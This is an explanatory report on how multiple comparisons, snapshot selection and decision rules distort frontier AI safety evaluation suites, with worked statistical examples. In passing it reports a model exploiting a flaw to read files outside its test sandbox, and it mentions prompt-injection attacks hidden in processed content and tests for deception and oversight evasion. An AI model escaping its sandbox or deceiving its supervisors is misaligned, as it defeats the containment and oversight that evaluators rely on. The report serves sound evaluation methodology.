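# Multiple comparisons in frontier model evaluation suites

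## What a model evaluation suite is and how chance misleads it

AI companies run dozens of tests on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, before they release it. Some tests measure skill, and others measure danger, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or how often it deceives the people supervising it. An evaluation suite is the full set of tests that anyone runs on a model before a decision about it, including tests whose results stay private.

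Each test has some chance of giving a wrong answer, so the chance of at least one wrong answer grows with the number of tests. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem and have worked on it since the 1950s. It became acute in genetics once laboratories could test thousands of genes in one experiment. In model testing, a harmless model can produce an alarming result by luck, and people who know this can dismiss an alarming result that is real.

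### What the suite contains

Developers report much of the suite in a system card, a document they publish when they release the model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and it is about 210 pages long. The two names refer to the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic sorts its evaluations into seven areas.

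| Area | What the tests measure | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Abilities that could lead to catastrophe | Two long virology planning tasks, with a score above 0.80 counting as notable |
| Cyber | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | 250 attempts to break into a component of the Firefox browser |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Responses to harmful and innocent requests | Prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages |
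| Agentic safety | Misuse or hijacking of a model that acts through software tools | 122 coding requests, ten runs each |
| Alignment | Deception, cheating and evasion of oversight | An automated audit of behaviour |
| Model welfare | The model's expressed attitudes to its situation | Automated interviews |
| Capabilities | General skill | About three dozen public and private benchmarks |

Each comparison of a result with a reference (a threshold, an earlier model or a human baseline) is a chance to be wrong, so counting tests understates the number of chances. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images. Anthropic compared that score with those of human experts (0.221 on average), Claude Opus 5 (0.55) and Claude Mythos 5 (0.59), which makes three comparisons from one test. The ranking of the two older models reversed when the test software was updated. Opus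 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the previous version, and Mythos 5 leads by 0.59 to 0.55 on the updated one. Anthropic does not consider these shifts meaningful.

Breaking results down by policy area and language creates more comparisons. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make up to 112 combinations, and comparing each with the four earlier models in the same table would give 448 comparisons. Anthropic publishes the overall rates and separate rates for a few subjects, including child safety and disordered eating. It also attributes most of Fable 5.1's overall shortfall against Opus 5 to illegal substances but publishes no separate rate for that subject on these prompts, so its staff looked at more of the breakdown than the tables show.

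Developers add still more results by separately testing snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training. Anthropic generally tests several before it settles on a risk level. It also gave METR, an outside organisation that assesses dangerous capabilities, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. The capabilities chapter of the card names far fewer, so a good part of the suite probably remains unpublished.

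Anthropic uses these results to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires action, and to choose the safeguards for each version. External testers contribute to those risk judgments and to the decision to launch. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight.

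### How a single test goes wrong

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default assumption that the tester keeps unless the data count strongly against it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives the example of a null hypothesis that two models are tied. In a safety test, the null hypothesis is usually that the danger is absent, or that the new model is no worse than the old one.

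The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. The September system card reports tests by Gray Swan, a security firm that attacked models with instructions hidden in the content they were processing. In tests where the model operated a computer screen, 2 of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. If the two models are equally vulnerable, each of the seven successes had an even chance of falling on either model, like a coin toss. Seven tosses split 5–2 or more unevenly 45% of the time, so the p-value is 0.45. This is consistent with Anthropic's description of the difference as indistinguishable from noise. It does not mean there is a 45% chance that the models are equally vulnerable, because the calculation assumes that they are.

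A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured score to 1.96 above it, where the standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 improper requests about elections, which is consistent with one failure, while four earlier models scored 100%. One failure in 300 gives a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points and a margin of about 0.65; Anthropic reports 0.66. The interval extends past 100%, which suggests that the formula is less reliable for scores near the maximum. One failed prompt is too little evidence to conclude that the new model is worse on elections than the earlier ones.

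Testers choose a cut-off, written α (alpha), and count a p-value below it as a signal. By convention, α is 0.05. At that level, a well-built test of a harmless model gives a false alarm, meaning a result that signals danger when there is none, 5% of the time. If a model has not become more willing to help with fraud, one in twenty runs of a test for that change will still suggest that it has.

That 5% rate depends on correct standard errors. Test questions often come in related groups, and ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages. Anthropic found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard error on popular tests. If the true standard error is three times the one in the formula, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about half the time. Safety tests also contain related groups. Anthropic's new test of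 influence operations generates ten conversations from each of sixteen scenarios, so the 160 conversations are not independent. In the Gray Swan comparison, all five successes against Opus 5 came from one of the fourteen scenarios, so the coin-toss calculation, if anything, overstates the evidence for that gap.

The opposite error is a missed signal, which occurs when the tests, or the people reading them, miss a real danger. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 exploiting a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain a model during a test. The partner investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed both this case and its more serious recent incidents in cyber testing.

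Power is the probability that a test detects a danger that is present. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, and a test raises an alarm at the first harmful answer. The chance that *n* independent prompts all pass is 0.99ⁿ, so the power is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%. If the model gives a harmful answer to only one prompt in a thousand, a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, would find no harmful answers 59% of the time, so its power is 41%. A clean result then gives little information about the harm rate. Kaur finds that it is 0.77 times as probable at one harmful answer in a thousand as at one in two thousand, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all.

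### How errors add up across a suite

Suppose a developer runs *m* independent tests on a model that is harmless in every respect they cover. Each test raises a false alarm with probability α and so stays quiet with probability 1 − α. Because the tests are independent, the probability that all of them stay quiet is 1 − α multiplied by itself *m* times, or (1 − α)ᵐ. Either every test stays quiet or at least one raises an alarm, so

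P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

The number of false alarms to expect is simpler, *m* × α. With α at 5% the two quantities grow as follows.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |
| 212 | over 99.9% | 10.6 |

The row for sixty tests matches an example in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), where the same arithmetic gives three false discoveries by chance. The last row uses the number of benchmarks that Anthropic shared with METR and assumes one comparison per benchmark, with a 5% cut-off. Those benchmarks mostly measure skill rather than danger, so the row only illustrates scale.

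Real tests are seldom independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair, six comparisons in all. The formula for independent tests gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. In 2,000 simulated runs, at least one pair looked different only 19% of the time, because comparisons that share a model tend to go wrong together. That is still almost four times the nominal 5%. This dependence doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it concentrates them in fewer runs, which tend to have several each.

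The same paper gives a real example, comparing six small open models on 1,497 questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. Five of the fifteen pairs of models differed significantly at the 5% level. Only three of those differences remained significant after a correction, which sets a stricter standard for each result to allow for the number of comparisons.

Statisticians call a set of comparisons a family and measure its errors in two main ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm, or false positive, in the family. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses this definition for model evaluations. The formula above gives exactly this rate for independent tests of a harmless model. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised, where the share is zero if no alarms are raised.

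If the model is harmless, every alarm is false, and the family-wise error rate equals the false discovery rate. The two can differ when some of the dangers are real. If a suite raises thirty alarms and three are false, it has failed by the family-wise standard, just as it would have with one false alarm. By the false discovery standard, a tenth of the alarms are false, which a team with time to investigate all thirty may find acceptable.

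### A suite of twenty invented tests

This report uses an invented suite of twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, as a running example. The model being tested is either harmless in every domain or dangerous in only one, say biological weapons. Three tests cover that domain, and each detects the danger, if it exists, 60% of the time. The other seventeen cover domains where the model is harmless.

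In the good case, the developer sees at least one alarm 64% of the time and exactly one 38% of the time. A developer who withholds the model or rebuilds its safeguards because of such an alarm is acting on noise. This delays the release, and a team that responds to a false alarm at most releases will also learn to expect that alarms are false.

In the bad case, all three relevant tests miss the danger 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and only one raises an alarm another 28.8% of the time. So in roughly a third of such releases, a dangerous model triggers at most one alarm in the domain where it is dangerous. The seventeen other tests produce at least one false alarm 58% of the time, which is the family-wise error rate in this case. The false discovery rate is about 27%, since most of the alarms are now true. A developer who dismisses the lone biological alarm because twenty tests yield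 one false alarm on average is dismissing a real danger.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of how much a model helps people do harm, argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and recommends a power of at least 95%. No single test in the invented suite has power close to that. Together, the three biological tests have a 93.6% chance of raising at least one alarm about a dangerous model, but this helps only a developer who acts on a single alarm. A developer who applies that standard to all twenty tests will act against a harmless model 64% of the time.

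## Listing every comparison before the results arrive

The 64% figure for the invented suite assumes that the developer made exactly twenty comparisons. In a real suite, the number is hard to recover afterwards because staff can score one test in several ways, run it on several versions of the model, and look at all the scores before deciding which one counts as the result. Three alarms are unremarkable among sixty planned comparisons, but much harder to interpret when nobody knows how many comparisons were made. Listing every comparison before anyone sees a score avoids this problem.

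### What belongs on the list

The list starts with the tests, most of which yield more than one score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports results on OpenRCA, a benchmark that asks models to find the causes of 335 software failures in telecoms, banking and an online marketplace. Three sector scores and an overall score, each compared with those of two earlier models, make eight comparisons. Opus 4.6 led in all eight, so reporting only some of them would not have changed which model came first. A list also shows which sub-scores were left out. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench has three parts, but Anthropic reported only two. It omitted the airline part because that part had loopholes, described in an earlier card, that nobody had yet fixed.

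Test settings can determine which model scores higher. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at its maximum effort setting and 62.7% at the next one down. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored between the two, at 62.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% with the standard prompt and 81.4% with a prompt that urged it to use its tools more than 100 times. Opus 4.5 again scored between the two, at 80.9%. Gaps this small mean little on a capability benchmark, but on a safety test a similar gap could change whether a model crosses a threshold.

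The software around the model can have a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% with the test software it used for its own model, Opus 4.6, and at 64.7% with OpenAI's. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, so it led by 7.9 points or 0.7 points, depending on which software GPT-5.2-Codex used. In one test of AI research skill, an experimental scaffold (a program that organises the model's work and passes it instructions and results) more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance compared with the standard scaffold.

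Scoring choices can reverse a result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the safety scores of six models with and without scaffolds. When Gringras counted answers as unsafe if the scoring program couldn't read them, a scaffold called ReAct appeared to make Gemini 3 Pro 1.6 points less safe. With those answers dropped, it appeared to make the model 0.6 points safer. The paper also compared a keyword search for refusals with an AI judge that read the answers. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One was the rate at which models leaked information while working on fragments of a task, which was 39.3% by keywords and 4.4% by the judge.

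The list also includes the reference points each score is compared with, and the total number of comparisons is found by multiplying the counts together. If the developer of the invented suite runs its twenty tests on three snapshots at two effort levels, and compares every score with both a threshold and an earlier model's score, it makes 20 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 240 comparisons. At a 5% significance cut-off, a harmless model would produce twelve false alarms on average.

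Few teams can treat 240 results as equally important. To keep the list workable, a team can mark one version of each test as primary, with its settings, scoring and reference, and list the other versions as checks on it. The team then reports whether the checks agree with the primary result, and cannot replace that result with a check that looks better.

### The best of several snapshots

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested multiple snapshots that had undergone broad safety training, multiple "helpful-only" snapshots without that training, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots were stronger in biology and related fields, and others in cyber or autonomous work. In what it called a conservative approach, Anthropic included all scores achieved by any snapshot in its final capability assessment. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the next thresholds for biological weapons or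 automated AI research.

The highest of several scores tends to overstate true ability. Suppose six snapshots have the same true ability, and each test score differs from it by independent, normally distributed noise. The highest of the six scores will be 1.27 standard errors too high on average. If the standard error is 3 percentage points, that is almost 4 points.

Taking the best of six scores also raises the chance of crossing a threshold. A single score whose true value lies two standard errors below the threshold crosses it 2.3% of the time. Six such scores all stay below it with probability 0.977⁶, or 87%, so the best of the six crosses it 13% of the time.

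The snapshots' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the snapshots usually answer the same questions. If those questions happen to suit this family of models, every snapshot scores too high, and picking the best one adds less upward bias than it would if the errors were independent. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the errors of any two snapshots.

| | One snapshot | Best of six, independent errors | Best of six, errors correlated at 0.7 |
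|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the true score, in standard errors | 0 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| True score two standard errors below the threshold: chance of crossing it | 2.3% | 13% | 8% |
| True score one standard error above the threshold: chance of falling below it | 16% | 0.002% | 3% |

The bottom row shows why a developer might still use the maximum. When a model is truly over the threshold, a single test misses it 16% of the time. Taking the highest of six scores misses it far less often, even when the errors are strongly correlated. A developer that considers a missed signal worse than a false alarm may reasonably accept the extra crossings in the middle row. The case for the maximum is stronger when the snapshots really differ, because the highest score then partly reflects an ability that training produced at some point and that further training might bring back. Helpful-only snapshots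 also show what a model can do when it does not refuse, which is closer to what an attacker who defeats the safeguards would get.

The maximum is misleading when compared with a score that was not selected the same way. If the new model's score is the best of six snapshots and the old model's comes from only one, the new model starts with an advantage of up to 1.27 standard errors. Anthropic describes its snapshots only as "multiple", so readers cannot work out the advantage. The list should state how many snapshots the team will test, how many times it will run each one, and whether the reference model had the same number of chances.

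### The same test at every release

A developer that reuses its tests on each new model risks new errors with every release. Suppose it runs one test with a 5% false-alarm rate at eight successive releases, and no model is dangerous. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If the developer runs all twenty tests in the invented suite at each release, it makes 160 comparisons and can expect eight false alarms.

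Seven earlier releases are no reason for the developer to apply a stricter standard at the eighth. Each release is a separate decision, and the new model may be dangerous whether or not the old ones were. The history matters when someone makes a claim about the whole series, such as that a test has raised its first alarm in two years. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, that alarm would be unremarkable.

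Repeating a test within one release is riskier. In the invented suite, a dangerous model passes any one biological test 40% of the time. If a team makes a minor adjustment after each alarm and tests again, up to three runs in all, it will get a pass 78% of the time even if the adjustments do nothing. The team should specify in the plan, before testing starts, what justifies another run, and it should count every run.

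The choice of reference model also matters over a series of releases. Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises by a quarter at each of eight releases, from 1% to almost 6%, and the developer tests each model on 1,000 prompts. Comparing each model with its predecessor has only a 13% chance of detecting the rise at the first step and a 32% chance at the last. Comparing the eighth model with the original detects it almost every time. Including one fixed, older reference model in the list requires an extra comparison but makes a slow decline easier to detect.

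### Which comparisons belong together

Once the list exists, the team must group the comparisons into families, the sets within which errors are counted together. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to start with the decision the results will inform, then identify the threats that matter to it, the abilities those threats require and the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. They define an evaluation suite as a collection of evaluations designed to support a specific decision about risk. That definition makes the decision a natural boundary for a family, because the harm of a false alarm is a wrong decision. A false alarm about cyber abilities doesn't affect the decision about biological safeguards unless the same decision depends on both.

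Where the family's boundary is drawn makes a large difference. Suppose that five tests in the invented suite concern cyber attacks, and that one decision about safeguards against misuse uses both these and the three biological tests. The table shows each possible family, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that the developer wants to keep the chance of any false alarm in the family at 5%.

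| Family | Tests | Chance of a false alarm if each test uses a 5% cut-off | Cut-off for each test that holds the family to 5% | Chance of detecting a real biological danger at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biological domain | 3 | 14% | 1.7% | 80% |
| The decision on misuse safeguards | 8 | 34% | 0.64% | 62% |
| The whole release | 20 | 64% | 0.26% | 46% |

With no adjustment, the three biological tests detect the danger 94% of the time. Correcting for all the tests in the release halves that rate, and most of the loss comes from guarding against false alarms about unrelated matters. Treating the whole release as one family makes sense if the developer would respond the same way to an alarm from any test, for example by postponing the launch.

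Families drawn by domain are easier to agree on because system cards are already organized by domain. They work poorly when one decision depends on several domains. A judgment about whether a model could do AI research unsupervised might use coding tests, long research tasks and tests of deception, and treating these as three separate families would understate the chance of a false alarm in that judgment. Some tests will belong to two families because two decisions rely on them, which is acceptable as long as the overlap is noted in the list.

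Anyone who chooses which comparisons belong in the family after seeing the results can influence the conclusion. A single alarm on a biological evaluation looks moderately surprising in a family of three comparisons and ordinary in a family of twenty, so a team under pressure to launch has a reason to prefer the larger family. Gekker and colleagues make the same point about thresholds. They want experts to agree on them during the design of a test, when disputes do much less damage than in the final assessment.

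### Tests that go wrong together

The calculations for families treat the tests as independent, but tests that share questions, an AI judge or software give fewer separate chances of a false alarm. Statisticians express this as an effective number of tests, which is the number of independent tests that would give the same chance of at least one false alarm. The six comparisons that Mandujano Reyes simulated had an effective number of about four.

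Dale Nyholt, a geneticist, proposed a formula in 2004 for estimating this number when genetic markers are correlated. It uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the tests, which describe how far the results vary along a few shared directions. For *m* tests, the effective number is

*m*ₑ = 1 + (*m* − 1) × (1 − V/*m*),

where V is the variance of the eigenvalues. Independent tests have eigenvalues that all equal 1, so V is zero and the effective number is *m*. Tests that always agree have one eigenvalue equal to *m* and the rest equal to zero, which makes V equal to *m* and the effective number 1.

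When every pair of tests has the same correlation ρ, V equals *m*ρ² and the formula becomes 1 + (*m* − 1)(1 − ρ²). For twenty tests with a correlation of 0.7, this gives 1 + 19 × 0.51, or about 10.7. Using 10.7 instead of 20 in the formula for independent tests lowers the calculated chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to 42%.

That is still too high. If the scores are normally distributed and each test is one-sided, direct calculation gives 24%, so the twenty tests behave like about five independent ones. Nyholt's formula can also overstate the effective number when tests form clusters. Ten copies of one test plus ten independent tests amount to eleven independent tests, but the formula gives 15.5. In either case, a developer who relied on the formula would set stricter cut-offs than necessary and lose power.

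A harder problem is estimating the correlation between the tests' errors on the same model, which affects how often they raise false alarms together. The correlation between benchmark scores across models is a poor substitute, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others simply by being more capable overall. Estimating the correlation between errors requires repeated runs with fresh questions, and few teams have many such runs. When a team knows how its tests share questions and judges, simulating the whole suite is more reliable than any single formula.

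Shared questions can also make comparisons more precise. When two setups answer the same items, a hard item lowers both scores, so the difference between them is less noisy. Gringras found that ReAct lowered safety by an average of 0.8 percentage points. His main interval, which accounts for the shared items, runs from −1.2 to −0.2. An interval that ignored them would run from −1.7 to +0.2 and include zero.

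### Committing to the plan

Pre-registration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Clinical researchers have long done it, and psychologists took it up after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did. She argues that researchers who experiment on AI agents should also pre-register their studies.

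Gringras pre-registered the scoring rules, the main statistical model and four main hypotheses about scaffolds for a set of safety tests before collecting 62,808 responses from six models. He analysed 60,112 of them in the version of the paper dated 1 October 2026. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model works in steps and may call simple tools. In the multi-agent setup, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In map-reduce, the model divides a task into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

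He also registered equivalence bounds of plus or minus 2 percentage points, because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. A scaffold counts as practically equivalent to direct use only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies inside the bounds. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

ReAct and the multi-agent setup each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons, but within the registered equivalence bounds. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 queries. The first version of the paper, in March, reported the multi-agent effect as 0.6 points and not significant. The effect's significance changed between versions but the equivalence result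 did not, which suggests that registered bounds can give more stable conclusions than a p-value cut-off.

Gringras compared scaffolds with direct use one benchmark at a time, and only four of the twelve comparisons met the equivalence rule. The multi-agent setup's small average effect hid a fall of about 7.6 points on bias and a rise of 4.1 on truthfulness. A team that had listed only the average in advance would have reported that this scaffold made no practical difference.

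The registered plan also listed 29 analytic dimensions, which are points where a researcher could reasonably choose between methods. They covered scoring, the statistical model, the data, the removal of identifying clues from answers, and the configuration of the tests. Gringras planned to run between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations of these choices, but ran 18 in the main analysis, varying three choices, and 384 in an exploratory one, varying nine. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. The multi-agent setup lowered average safety in the main result but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the exploratory combinations. Gringras didn't correct for the number of combinations, so the individual p-values in either grid deserve little weight. The original plan is public, so readers can see that the grid shrank. Gringras also lists the change in a table of nine deviations, along with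 a configuration error that halved the output limit for scaffolded answers.

Vaccaro offers a broader catalogue of choices for a team that is writing its list. Her taxonomy contains 31 of them in seven categories.

| Category | Examples of choices | How a choice could change a safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model version, temperature, computing budget | Testing only the snapshot that refuses most |
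| Agent scaffolding and environment | Memory, tools, number of agents | Withholding a tool that the task requires |
| Prompt engineering | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions | Rewording a request until the model declines |
| Experimental design | Tasks, items, samples per condition | Stopping after a run of clean answers |
| Response processing | Reading answers, handling refusals, retries | Repeating only the runs that failed |
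| Analysis pipeline | Outcome measure, statistical test, exclusions | Changing the pass mark after seeing scores |
| Reporting | Omitted conditions, undisclosed pilot studies | Presenting a chance finding as a prediction |

Vaccaro showed how much such choices can matter by testing whether models exhibit anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme values, which makes 2,430 versions of one experiment. On her index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could choose three models from different companies, report that they all anchor as people do, and present this selected result as robust.

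Vaccaro argues for pre-registering even cheap experiments, because their low cost makes it so easy to run an undisclosed search. She is replying to researchers who consider pre-registration pointless in this setting, and quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that its benefit is hard to see when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Her argument seems stronger still for a company testing its own product, because the people running the tests may have a launch date to meet.

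A more serious objection is that a fixed plan covers only what its authors thought of. Anthropic investigated unexpected language switching in Opus 4.6. Its internal cyber testing also found signs of abilities that the company had expected to appear later and that its benchmarks missed. Gekker and colleagues accept that listing every threat beforehand is often infeasible, and they recommend refining the list as work proceeds. Bugs are also hard to foresee. One of Gringras's programs read the pronoun "I" at the start of an answer as the choice of option I. Fixing the bug cut the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15. None of his planned checks caught it, and he found it by reading the raw answers.

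Vaccaro replies that a plan can allow exploration. The team labels planned results as confirmatory and unplanned ones as exploratory, then tests an important surprise in a new planned study. Gringras did something close to this. The map-reduce results led him to suspect that question format mattered, because the scaffold hid the multiple-choice options from the parts of the system doing the work. He designed a follow-up with 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, fixed the design before collecting the data and labelled the study exploratory. Five models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% of the time in open-ended form, a larger gap than any scaffold's average effect.

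A result labeled exploratory is weaker statistical evidence than the same result from a planned test, but if it suggests danger, a developer can still delay a launch while it repeats the test. The label is only as trustworthy as the record behind it, since a team could explore freely and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that data collection has not begun. This makes the deception riskier but doesn't prevent it. Publishing the questions in a biological weapons test could help attackers or contaminate later training data. A developer can instead give a dated copy of the plan to an outside tester, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file and reveal the contents later.

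### A one-page plan

The plan below adapts Vaccaro's template to a safety suite. The right-hand column shows the plan filled in for the invented suite's three biological tests.

| Field | What the team writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The choice that the results will inform, and who makes it | Whether to add biological safeguards; the safety committee decides |
| Model versions | Every snapshot, and how to combine their scores | Three snapshots, two of them helpful-only; use the highest score and report all three |
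| Tests and sub-scores | Each score that anyone will examine | Three overall scores; six topic scores as checks |
| Settings | Exact prompts, tools, effort level, number of runs | Prompts attached; web search on; maximum effort; ten runs |
| Scoring | The judge, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers | Named AI judge; experts re-score 100 answers; unreadable answers reported separately |
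| References | Thresholds, earlier models and human baselines | A fixed threshold for each test; last year's model, also as the best of three snapshots |
| Primary comparisons | One for each test, with its cut-off | Highest score against the threshold; 5% false-alarm rate after allowing for three snapshots |
| Family | The comparisons whose errors count together, and why | The three primary comparisons, because only they inform this decision |
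| Shared errors | Questions, judges or software that tests have in common | Tests 1 and 2 share a judge; simulate the joint false-alarm rate |
| Margin for "no change" | The largest difference that would not affect the decision | 2 percentage points from last year's model |
| Repeats | Earlier releases tested this way, and grounds for another run | Fourth release; rerun only after a documented software fault |
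| Pilot history | What the team tried before writing the plan | Five prompt versions, on an older model only |
| Deviations and surprises | Where changes and unplanned findings go | Dated log; unplanned findings marked exploratory |
| Commitment | Date, signatures and the holder of an outside copy | Signed before the first run; copy with an outside tester |

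## Choosing a rule that turns many results into one decision

A team can follow its plan exactly, collect twenty results and still disagree about whether to launch because it didn't decide beforehand what a mixture of alarms and clean results would mean. It needs a suite-level decision rule, written or not, that turns all the results into one decision. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify decides whether to release product changes. Their rule has to cover every possible combination of results. Without such a rule, they argue, a company can control the error rate of each test but not the risk of a wrong decision, and its teams may hold themselves to different standards.

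### Counting alarms

The simplest rule is to act on any alarm, where acting means withholding the model or strengthening its safeguards. Under this rule, a team using the invented suite would act on 64% of harmless models. It would miss a model with a biological danger only if all three biological tests raised no alarm (6.4%) and neither did any of the seventeen other tests (0.95¹⁷, or 41.8%). Both happen 2.7% of the time, so the team would act on 97% of such models. Few rules miss fewer dangerous models, but each added test increases the share of harmless models the team acts on, which gives it a reason not to test for new dangers.

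A developer can instead act only when a model triggers at least *k* alarms. If *k* is three, the developer takes no action on a harmless model that triggers none, one or two. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *j* alarms as the number of ways to choose *j* tests from twenty, times 0.05ʲ × 0.95²⁰⁻ʲ. The chance is 35.8% for no alarms, 37.7% for one and 18.9% for two, so the developer would act on the remaining 7.5% of harmless models.

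For the dangerous model, we take each possible number of biological alarms and calculate how often adding the alarms from the other seventeen tests leaves the total below three.

| Biological alarms | Probability | False alarms elsewhere that keep the total below three | Probability | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 0, 1 or 2 | 95.0% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0 or 1 | 79.2% | 22.8% |
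| 2 | 43.2% | 0 | 41.8% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 21.6% | Impossible | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 47%, so the rule acts on only 53% of dangerous models. Only three of the twenty tests can detect this danger, and all three raise an alarm just 21.6% of the time. The other 31 percentage points are cases where the developer catches the dangerous model only because an unrelated test raised a false alarm. Counting alarms across domains works better for a model that is slightly dangerous in every domain. If each of the twenty tests had a 20% chance of detecting such a model, at least three would raise an alarm 79% of the time.

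Counting alarms within each domain works better when the danger is concentrated in one domain. Suppose the suite has three biological tests, five cyber tests and four other domains with three tests each, and the developer acts on two alarms in the same domain. It acts on 5.8% of harmless models and 67% of dangerous ones, and both rates are better than those from requiring three alarms anywhere. The rule can't work for a domain with only one test, and the developer has to fix the boundaries between domains before seeing the results.

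Requiring every test in a domain to raise an alarm is stricter still. This makes sense when the tests measure separate steps of an attack and failure at any one step would stop the attacker. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on common practice among AI developers, calls such steps bottlenecks. It also warns that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, and that an attacker may use a second model for the step the first one cannot do. The rule also makes it more likely that a real danger is missed because of test errors. If three tests each independently detect a real ability 60% of the time, all three do so only 21.6% of the time.

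### Stages, scores and committees

Under staged testing, an alarm on a quick test leads to a slower test instead of directly to action. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical sequence. Developers first compare the new model with earlier ones on mostly automated benchmarks, which takes days. If the results are inconclusive, they test for specific bottlenecks, which can take up to a couple of weeks. The last stage simulates a large part of an attack, for instance by giving novices a laboratory task with and without the model. The Forum presents this order as a guide, since developers often run stages in parallel.

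Suppose any alarm in the hypothetical suite leads to a follow-up study of that domain. The study raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real danger 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first test's. The developer then acts on 4.6% of harmless models and 85% of dangerous ones, and runs about one study per harmless release.

The study can't catch a danger that the first-stage tests miss, so the first stage limits how many dangerous models the whole procedure can detect. If scores are normally distributed and the developer loosens the first-stage cut-off from 5% to 20%, the developer acts on 91% of dangerous models, but the number of studies per harmless release rises to about three and the rate of action on harmless models rises to 15%. The Forum reports that developers may choose to send too many models on to further testing, because missing a harmful ability is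 worse than running an extra test.

A weighted score combines all the results into one number with one cut-off. It uses the size of each result, so a test that narrowly fails to raise an alarm still contributes. How well the score works depends on the weights. With normally distributed scores and equal weights, a cut-off that acts on 5% of harmless models catches only 36% of dangerous ones, because seventeen irrelevant tests dilute the three relevant biological ones. Putting all the weight on the biological tests raises this to 95%, but the developer would have to know in advance where the danger lay, and the score would not detect any other danger. Schultzberg and colleagues also raise the practical objections that agreeing on a single score takes long research and strong alignment within a company, and that staff may struggle to understand a complicated one.

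| Rule | Acts on a harmless model | Acts on a model with a biological danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 64% | 97% |
| At least two alarms anywhere | 26% | 83% |
| At least three alarms anywhere | 7.5% | 53% |
| Two alarms in the same domain | 5.8% | 67% |
| Every test in one domain | 0.06% | 22% |
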